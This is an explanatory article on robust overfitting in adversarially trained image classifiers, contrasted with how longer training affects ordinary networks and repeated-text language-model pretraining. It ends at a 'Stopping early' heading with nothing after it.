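# Why longer training helps ordinary neural networks but harms adversarially trained ones

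## What do ordinary and adversarial training each do?

Longer training on ordinary images usually makes a neural network better at classifying new images, or at least no worse. When a network trains on images altered by an attack, its resistance to attacks on new images usually peaks partway through training and then falls somewhat, even though its resistance on the training images keeps rising.

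*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this decline robust overfitting. It is odd because the two kinds of training can use the same network, images, optimiser and training schedule. Adversarial training just adds one operation to each training step.

### The ordinary recipe

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each class. Its output depends on its weights, and even a small modern network has several million of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

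At each step, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate scales the move. Computing the gradient over the whole training set would take too long, so each step uses a small random batch of examples. One pass through all the batches is an epoch.

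Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. At the common batch size of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. These planned cuts are called learning-rate decay. The large early steps change the weights quickly, and the smaller later steps allow fine adjustments that large steps would overshoot.

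Training error is the share of training images that the network gets wrong, and test error is the same share for images held back from training. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. Longer training does harm when test error starts to rise. The gap can also widen while test error is still falling, if training error falls faster.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation. They found the perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The altered image is called an adversarial example. If a network correctly assigns image x to class c, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines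 an adversarial example as any valid image within distance ε of x that the network assigns to another class.

The distance ε is the perturbation radius. Researchers most often measure it by the largest change to any single number in the image, a measure written ℓ∞, and on CIFAR-10 they usually set it to 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attack may shift every one of them by up to 8 levels. (Some experiments limit the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead, written ℓ2.)

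*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small shifts matter because their effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m. An attack that moves every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Deep networks aren't linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply, and a single-step attack based on that assumption fooled a wide range of them.

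### Two objectives

Write θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its label, L for the loss and E for the average over examples. Standard training looks for

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

and adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

The second formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its inner part describes an attack, which picks the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. Its outer part describes training against that attack. When ε is zero, the two objectives are the same. The minimax form is appealing because a small inner maximum for an image would guarantee that no permitted perturbation can do much harm there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, read the formula as a game between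 a trainer and an attacker.

Neither the attack problem nor the training problem can be solved exactly for a deep network. In practice, each batch gets a few steps that adjust the attack, followed by one step that updates the network's weights.

### One step of adversarial training

The usual attacker is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation inside the permitted range. Then it computes a gradient much as the optimiser does, but with respect to the image, holding the weights fixed. It moves every number in the image by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient. Last comes the projection: any entry of δ that has left the range goes back to the nearest edge. In symbols,

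δ ← clip( δ + α × sign(gradient of L with respect to x, taken at x + δ) ), where clip cuts each entry to between −ε and ε.

Implementations also keep pixel values within their valid range. Rice and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Eight steps would move a pixel value from one end of the interval allowed by that radius to the other, so ten are enough to reach any corner of the allowed region from any starting point.

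For example, suppose an "image" consists of two numbers, (0.5, 0.4), and its true class is positive. The classifier has weights (2, −1), so its score is twice the first number minus the second, and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The score here is 0.6, so the prediction is right. The loss for a positive example is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which comes to 0.44. In this example, ε is 0.3, α is 0.2, and the random start is δ = (−0.2, 0.05).

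The attack begins at (0.3, 0.45), where the score has already dropped to 0.15. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about (−0.93, 0.46). Moving each coordinate by 0.2 in the direction of its gradient's sign gives δ = (−0.4, 0.25). The first entry is out of range, so the projection changes δ to (−0.3, 0.25). The perturbed input is now (0.2, 0.65), with a score of −0.25 and a loss of 0.83, and the classifier misclassifies it. One more step puts δ in the corner at (−0.3, 0.3), where the loss is 0.85. For a linear classifier, that corner is the true worst case. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction from place to place, so the attack needs more steps and may still miss the maximum.

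The trainer then computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the perturbed input (0.2, 0.7) and takes a gradient step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go from (2, −1) to about (2.011, −0.960). Ordinary training would have taken the step on the clean input instead, giving about (2.018, −0.986). This small difference matters because the most an attack can lower this classifier's score is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The adversarial step reduces that sum from 3 to about 2.97, while the ordinary step raises it very slightly.

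The trainer treats the perturbed image as fixed when updating the weights, even though the attacker would respond to any change in them. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation according to which the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the whole minimax loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for deep networks. The support is therefore partly empirical. The adversarial training loss fell steadily in their runs. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a single run usually finds about as high a loss as gradient-based search can reach.

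All this is expensive. Ten attack steps and one weight update need roughly eleven times the computation of an ordinary step.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and robust error is the share it misclassifies under that attack. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

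Making a network robust normally lowers its clean accuracy. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design after standard training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between robust and clean accuracy. TRADES adds to the loss on the clean image a weighted penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and the perturbed image. In the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The usual weight is 6, which *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses.

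Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. The Mądry network scored 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so any measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and is sometimes far above it. Croce and Hein attributed PGD's weakness partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so it stalls and the network looks robust even if it isn't.

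Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that doesn't shrink as the network grows more confident. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points. The Mądry network dropped 3 points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the drops for other models with plain adversarial training were mostly about as small. PGD is thus good enough for tracking an ordinary adversarial training run, but not for judging a new defence.

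AutoAttack may need well over a thousand gradient computations for a single image, which is too many to repeat on a whole test set after every epoch. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of defences, uses the usual compromise. It runs PGD on validation images after each epoch to decide when to stop training, and AutoAttack on the finished models.

### Best and final checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training. Rice and colleagues define the best checkpoint as the one with the lowest robust test error at any point in the run, and their final figure is an average over the last five epochs. Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on separate validation images under 20-step PGD, and compared it with the network after 200 epochs. Their results for plain adversarial training of a PreActResNet-18, a fairly small network, on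 CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Measure | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.61% | 84.67% |
| Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | 52.51% | 46.20% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 47.51% | 42.31% |

Seeing the decline requires comparing robust accuracy on held-out images at two points in the same run. Reporting only the best checkpoint gives 52.5% and hides the later drop, while reporting only the final one makes the method look mediocre throughout. The other measurements taken during training don't reveal the problem, because robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising and clean test accuracy, in this case, rises by three points. Robust test accuracy falls by 6.3 points under PGD and 5.2 under AutoAttack, so the decline is not specific to one attack.

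Saving the best checkpoint is common in standard training too, but as Rice and colleagues point out, test loss tends to improve gradually through the run, so the best checkpoint is usually one of the last. As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed a difference when training a network on adversarial versions of handwritten digits. Its error on clean validation images had levelled off but its error on adversarial ones had not, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop.

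The gap is still there in recent work. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network for 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser. Clean accuracy rose from 78.6% at the best checkpoint to 82.4% at the last, while robust accuracy fell from 45.8% to 41.7%.

Reporting the best checkpoint slightly overstates a method's performance, because it is the best of many noisy measurements and would beat the final checkpoint by a small margin even if longer training did no harm. But the noise is too small to explain gaps like these. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust error varied by about 0.4 percentage points over the last five epochs. To check whether choosing the checkpoint on the test set had exaggerated the peak, they also chose one using 1,000 held-out training images. Its robust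 test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run.

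## Does ordinary training really keep improving with more epochs?

The best-known case for long training comes from Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*. Their claim was about the number of weight updates, which isn't quite the same thing as the number of epochs, and it came out of a study of batch size. (The title turns around that of a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, "Train faster, generalize better", whose theoretical bound favours short runs.)

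### What the large-batch experiments found

Large batches are useful because many processors can share the work of each update. But networks trained with them tend to do worse on new images, and Keskar and colleagues had found that the gap remained even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. Hoffer and colleagues suspected that the large-batch runs did worse because they made too few updates.

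With batches of 4,096, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 13 updates, compared with 391 for batches of 128. The larger batch is 32 times the size, so a large-batch run needs 32 times as many epochs to make about the same number of updates. A 200-epoch schedule becomes 6,400 epochs, with the learning-rate cuts postponed by the same factor.

For each of several networks, the team started from the published small-batch schedule, switched to batches of 4,096, and then made three changes in turn. First, they raised the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the batch sizes (about 5.7 for a ratio of 32), which keeps the random scatter of the updates about the same. Next, they applied batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using the mean and spread of the current batch, to groups of 128 images instead of all 4,096. Last, they lengthened the schedule until the large-batch run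 made as many updates as the small-batch one. The validation accuracies for three of the networks were as follows.

| Training run | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | VGG, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 92.83% | 92.30% | 73.70% |
| Large batch, same epochs | 86.10% | 84.1% | 68.15% |
| + higher learning rate | 89.30% | 88.6% | 69.05% |
| + normalisation in small groups | 90.50% | 91.50% | 71.20% |
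| + as many updates as the small batch | 93.07% | 93.03% | 73.57% |

For ResNet-44, the large batch lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. The first two changes recovered 4.4 points without any extra updates, and the longer schedule added another 2.6. The extra updates therefore account for well under half of the recovery, and the share is even smaller for VGG.

This experiment is also weaker evidence about epochs than the paper's title suggests. It compares runs with equal numbers of updates, so it doesn't show whether the small-batch run would have improved with more training. It does show that a network can go through the same images 32 times as often as usual without visible harm. The same paper has more direct evidence for long training. Practitioners usually cut the learning rate once validation error stops falling, for fear of overfitting. Hoffer and colleagues kept the initial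 high rate past that point, while training error kept falling and validation error stayed flat. When they cut the rate, validation error dropped sharply and the finished network was substantially more accurate.

### Does the distance travelled explain it?

To explain these results, Hoffer and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. During the high-learning-rate phase, the distance grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates, at every batch size they tried.

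They compared this to a particle wandering at random over a rugged landscape, where height stands for the loss. The time needed to cross a barrier by random steps grows exponentially with the barrier's height. If the barriers get higher in proportion to the distance d that the particle has to cover, covering that distance takes about e^d steps, so the distance covered after t steps grows like log t. To check the assumption about height, they moved the starting weights of a ResNet-44 in 1,000 random directions by varying amounts, and found that the typical change in loss was proportional to the distance.

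The last part of the argument is about flat minima, which are wide regions of weights where the loss stays low. If flat minima generalise better, and reaching one of width d means travelling at least that far, then finding a good solution may take around e^d updates. That would explain why a long phase at a high learning rate helps even when the validation error isn't changing.

The authors call this argument informal and say openly that it assumes flatness matters. That assumption is shaky because, in the kind of network they used, one can multiply all the weights going into a neuron by some number and divide the weights coming out by the same number. The network still computes exactly the same thing, but its minimum can look as sharp as one likes. Logarithmic growth of the weights also has another explanation that needs no barriers (see below).

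The number of updates doesn't fully determine test accuracy either. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 updates at different batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Test accuracy fell from 94.9% with batches of 2,048 to 92.5% with batches of 16,384, even though the network trained with the larger batches processed eight times as many images.

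Smith and colleagues attribute this to gradient noise. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the true gradient, and the strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. With very large batches, training becomes unstable before the learning rate is high enough to maintain the noise. Mori and Ueda (2020) support this explanation in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, where they added noise to large-batch training and got better generalisation than with small batches. Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022) offer a different explanation in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that large batches hamper optimisation by making a layer's outputs nearly redundant. They too cite work in which unlimited training failed to close the gap.

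These findings conflict less than they seem to. Hoffer and colleagues mostly used batches of 4,096, while the clear failure at equal updates came at 16,384. Matching the number of updates seems to work for moderately large batches but not for very large ones. Both groups also find that the early phase at a high learning rate is valuable. When Smith and colleagues raised the epoch budget 128-fold at a batch size of 64, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy only halved, while the rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16. A long run therefore does best on new images with a learning rate much higher than the one that minimizes training loss.

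### What goes on improving after training error reaches zero

It's still odd that more training should help once a network classifies every training image correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) explains exactly why in a simple case, a linear classifier trained on two classes of data that a straight boundary separates perfectly.

Suppose all the labels are positive, which we can arrange by flipping the sign of the negative examples. The classifier is then right about example x whenever the score w·x is above zero. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), is never zero, so once every score is positive, the optimiser can always lower the loss by making the weights larger, and they grow without limit.

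How fast they grow follows from the shape of the loss. For large scores the loss is close to e^(−score), and so is the size of its gradient. With a single weight and a single example at x = 1, gradient descent in very small steps follows dw/dt = e^(−w), and the solution is w = log t, up to a constant that soon stops mattering. The loss e^(−w) therefore falls like 1/t. With many examples, those with the lowest scores contribute exponentially more to the gradient than the others, so in the long run only the examples closest to the boundary decide which way the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues proved that

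w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Its direction is the one that maximises the margin, meaning the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Nobody asked for a large margin in the objective. Gradient descent finds it anyway, if it runs for long enough.

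And it may have to run for very long. The difference between the current margin and the best possible one shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. Progress that took 1,000 steps to reach a certain gap needs a million steps to reach half that gap. Over the same stretch the training loss falls about a thousandfold, which makes it a poor guide to how much is left to gain. (The slow rate belongs to fixed step sizes. Nacson et al. (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for the exponential loss, steps that grow to make up for the vanishing gradient improve it to log t/√t.)

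### Why test loss can rise while test error falls

Even the maximum-margin boundary will usually misclassify some new examples, and the classifier becomes more confident in those mistakes as its weights grow. The loss on a misclassified example rises in proportion to log t, while the loss on correctly classified ones can't fall below zero. So the average test loss eventually rises, even if the boundary is improving.

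For example, suppose that early in training a classifier scores every test example either 1 or −1 and gets 12% of them wrong, with an average loss of 0.43. Later the scores are 6 and −6, and it gets only 9% wrong, but its average loss is 0.54. Test loss has risen by a quarter even though test error has fallen by a quarter.

Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate, without regularisation.

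| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss | Length of the last layer's weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 | 16.5 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 | 27.54 |

Using the validation loss to decide when to stop would have ended training at around epoch 50, with an error of 12.4% instead of 8.9%. The authors therefore advise using the validation error instead. But the table also shows that nearly all the improvement came before epoch 400, while the network was still getting a few training images wrong. The next 3,600 epochs lowered the error by only 0.2 points, which in a single run could easily be chance.

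The theorem doesn't cover that network as a whole. It extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer while the pattern of active neurons no longer changes. The optimiser matters too. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, didn't converge to the same maximum-margin solution in the paper's example. Many image-training recipes also include weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and so stops them from growing forever. The argument is therefore better as an explanation of how late improvement can happen than as a forecast for any particular network.

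A large margin isn't always good, either. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of classifier on data whose labels are partly random even given the true rule. With at least as many dimensions as training examples, some boundary still separates the training set perfectly, but only by fitting the random part. They proved that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the best possible loss as the dataset grows, but that the test loss becomes infinite if training runs to convergence. Classification error can suffer too. For a broad class of these problems, any classifier that fits the training data perfectly needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. In their simulation with 1,000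 examples in 2,000 dimensions, both the loss and the error got worse as gradient descent began to fit every training label.

The stopping time in the proof depends on knowing the true rule, so it can't be used directly in practice. Still, the proof shows that the optimistic version of the argument relies on the training labels being worth fitting exactly.

### Wrong labels and epoch-wise double descent

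Something similar happens in deep networks when some of the labels are wrong. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random incorrect label and trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs. The effect of longer training depended on the width:

- In small networks, which never came close to fitting the training set, test error kept falling.
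- In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose, so that stopping early was best.
- In large networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again.

The last pattern is epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again as training continues. A researcher who stopped training during the rise would correctly conclude that the network was overfitting at that point, but more training would have reversed at least part of the rise. In one setting, where 10% of the labels were wrong, the final error was lower than the first minimum.

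Nakkiran and colleagues explain all three patterns with one quantity, the effective model complexity of a training procedure. This is the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with almost no training error. It depends on the network and on how long it is trained, so it rises during a run. Predictions get worse when it is about equal to the number of training examples, because the network can then only just fit the data, and fitting the wrong labels distorts its predictions elsewhere. Beyond that point, many different solutions fit the training set, and the optimiser can find one that fits the wrong labels with less harm to other predictions. They present this explanation as a hypothesis. They have no principled way to set the threshold for "almost no" error, and they can't say in advance how wide the range of complexity that harms predictions will be.

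In ordinary training, the same team found no epoch-wise double descent in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with the original labels, but it appeared when they added 10% or 20% label noise. Under adversarial training, they did see a peak in robust error without added noise when they varied the size of the network. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tested smaller amounts of noise, averaging ten runs at each combination of width and noise. The effect didn't occur at any width when fewer than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. With 10% wrong, it was strong in wide networks, while narrow ones showed little or none at any noise level. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found a similar width threshold in convolutional networks with 20% noise. Networks above a certain width went through double descent, while the test error of narrower ones didn't come down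 within 4,000 epochs.

So a reasonably clean image dataset seems safe, but Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the problem may not require wrong labels. They think of label noise as a stand-in for anything that makes the data hard for a given kind of network to fit. If so, a low count of wrong labels would not rule the problem out.

### Repeating text

Language models are the clearest modern exception to the rule. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. For years developers had enough text that a model needed to see it only about once. But the supply of good text is growing more slowly than computing power, so developers now need to know how much a second, fifth or twentieth pass helps.

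The standard answer comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that training for about four epochs works almost as well as using fresh text, that worthwhile gains continue to roughly 16, and that gains end at 40. Their formula converts repeated tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that this amount has a ceiling. So under this formula, extra epochs eventually stop helping but never do harm.

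Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each run with single-pass runs on fresh text. If a model trained twice on a billion tokens performs as well as one trained once on 1.9 billion different tokens, a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. This value was between 0.87 and 1.02 for the second epoch and fell in later epochs, faster when there were fewer training tokens per parameter. In eight-epoch runs, the average repeated token had zero or negative value at 5 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, but was still worth about 0.65 at 300.

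Where Chai and Xiong could compare a repeated run with a single pass over the same text, the repeated run ended with a higher loss about a quarter of the time. They reduced the learning rate to fit each run's planned length, so these losses come from properly finished runs, not from ones that went on too long.

Repeating text raised the loss above what fresh text would have given, by an amount nearly proportional to the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. On a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs therefore fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the corpus grew along with the model. Going over one portion of the corpus several times before moving on to the next was worse than spreading the repeats out.

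Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, tracked the loss during training on corpora of 10 million to 100 million tokens. Validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached that point sooner. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models made the later rise smaller, and four such models together outperformed a single model of twice the width for the same computation. This suggests that part of the rise comes from errors specific to each network, which partly cancel out in an average, while errors that come from the shared text would remain.

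The turning point depends on the dataset and the training method. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proved for linear regression that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset. Stronger regularisation also helps. In the tuning runs of *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best amount of weight decay increased as the data was repeated more, especially in small models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated that randomly masking parts of the training text was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, can behave differently. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for long worked-out reasoning, repeating examples does better than adding new ones.

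Text stops being useful for training after a dozen passes, whereas CIFAR-10 images can be reused for thousands. A likely reason is that a photograph of a horse almost always has the label "horse", while a sentence can usually continue in many ways. A model that learns the exact next token of every training sentence therefore memorises a lot of random variation, much as in the noisy problems that Wu and colleagues analysed. Image training also often crops and flips the pictures at random, so the network rarely gets exactly the same input twice. Researchers also judge language models by their loss, which penalises overconfidence, but usually judge image classifiers by their error rate.

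### When the rule holds

For image classifiers, the evidence indicates that more updates usually lower the classification error on new images or leave it about the same, provided that nearly all the labels are correct, the network is large enough to fit the training set easily, and the learning rate stays high for a good part of the run before it drops. Most of the gain comes before or soon after training error reaches zero. This pattern doesn't extend to test loss, which can more than double over the same updates. It can also fail when more than a few per cent of the labels are wrong, and it fails for language models that train on the same text too many times. An ordinary CIFAR-10 run meets all three conditions, and at first sight an adversarial one does too.

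## What happens when adversarial training runs longer?

In an adversarial run on CIFAR-10, nearly all the labels are correct, the network is large and the learning rate stays high for a long time, yet the network ends up less robust than it was halfway through. Rice and colleagues found the same thing on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), CIFAR-100 (the same format as CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet (more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, using PGD, and recorded the share of test images the network got wrong.

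| Dataset and attack limit | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, final | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
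| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

Robust error rose in all eight runs. On the three smaller datasets it rose by 6.6 to 8.2 percentage points under ℓ∞ attacks and by 1.2 to 5.7 points under ℓ2 attacks. The noise was too small to explain the rise in any of those six runs.

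The ImageNet figures are much less reliable. Rice and colleagues took two networks that other researchers had already trained adversarially and continued training them at a low learning rate. The ℓ∞ network's robust error first fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to an average of 85.5% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. With that much noise, comparing the final average with the lowest value in the run exaggerates the gap. Clean error also rose by 13.5 points, so the network was getting worse in general. The paper gives three different radii for the ℓ2 attack on ImageNet, so that row is hard to compare with other results. The ImageNet runs show that a large dataset doesn't prevent the decline, but they don't show how large the decline normally is.

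### One run from start to finish

The ℓ∞ run on CIFAR-10 used a Wide ResNet and the 200-epoch schedule described earlier. The first 100 epochs look normal. At epoch 100 the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and robust test error falls immediately, reaching 43.2% shortly afterwards. It then rises for the rest of training. Most of the increase comes soon after the first learning rate cut, and the second cut, at epoch 150, brings no improvement. Robust error on the training images keeps falling throughout.

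Of the 10,000 test images, the best checkpoint classified 5,680 correctly under attack, and the final network classified about 4,860. Over the same epochs in the same run, the number of unmodified images classified correctly rose from 8,610 to about 8,660.

The decline can begin without a learning-rate cut. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust error began to rise before any cut, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't prevent the decline on CIFAR-10.

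The split that Wang and colleagues saw with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also appeared with a larger network and on other datasets.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, best → final | AutoAttack accuracy, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.61% → 84.67% | 47.51% → 42.31% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.38% → 87.04% | 51.94% → 45.87% |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.94% → 56.39% | 24.84% → 19.80% |
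| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 45.29% → 48.70% | 17.29% → 14.19% |

Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell in every case. On CIFAR-100, the network lost a fifth of its robust accuracy, although the drops look modest in percentage points.

### Which images lose their robustness?

An average can fall by a few points because a few images changed or because many changed in both directions. To find out which happened, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, followed individual CIFAR-10 test images from the best checkpoint to the last. They trained ResNet-18 networks with ten random seeds and attacked them with 20-step PGD.

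| Share of test images | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Robust at both checkpoints | 34.4% | 40.2% |
| Robust at the best checkpoint only | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Robust at the last checkpoint only | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Robust at neither | 52.1% | 48.7% |

With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy fell by a net 6.9 points between the best checkpoint and the end of training. Three images stopped withstanding the attack for every one that started to, and the network lost nearly a quarter of the images that had been robust at the best checkpoint.

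The final network still classified more than 95% of these lost images correctly without an attack. As Lee and Chung increased the size of the perturbation from zero, accuracy on them dropped steeply, while accuracy on the images that had stayed robust held up. The high clean accuracy is partly due to selection, because an image that once withstood an attack is probably easy to classify. Even so, it shows that the network can still recognize these images, although the boundary between classes has moved closer to them.

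Suppose that halfway through training an attacker has to alter an image by 10/255 to change the network's answer, and by the end only by 5/255. The network classifies the clean image correctly both times, but an attack with a radius of 8/255 fails the first time and succeeds the second. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each image is on, but robust accuracy also depends on the image's distance from the boundary, so clean accuracy can rise while robust accuracy falls.

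Lee and Chung also looked for the training images responsible. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six training methods with ten seeds each, and tested each network at its most robust epoch. Under attack, all 60 failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. They call these images robustly unlearnable, but the name is a little misleading, since a network does fit them if it trains for long enough.

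They then shuffled the labels of these hard images and trained again. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of easy images did serious harm. The network therefore seems to learn almost nothing useful from the hard images and fits them as if they were noise.

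Another experiment comes closer than this test to proving that the hard images cause the decline. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the easy images in their training sets with hard ones. The larger the share of hard images, the further robust test accuracy fell.

Their work on distillation also supports this. In adversarial distillation, a network (the student) learns to match the class probabilities of a robust network (the teacher) instead of fixed labels. Across five methods, students lost 7.2 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training when the teacher was confident about the hard images, but only 0.5 points when the teacher was unsure about them. Surprisingly, the confident teacher was the more robust of the two. The two teachers also differed in size and training data, but the pattern held across a larger set of public models, where the teacher's uncertainty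 on hard images predicted the student's final robustness well.

### Stopping early

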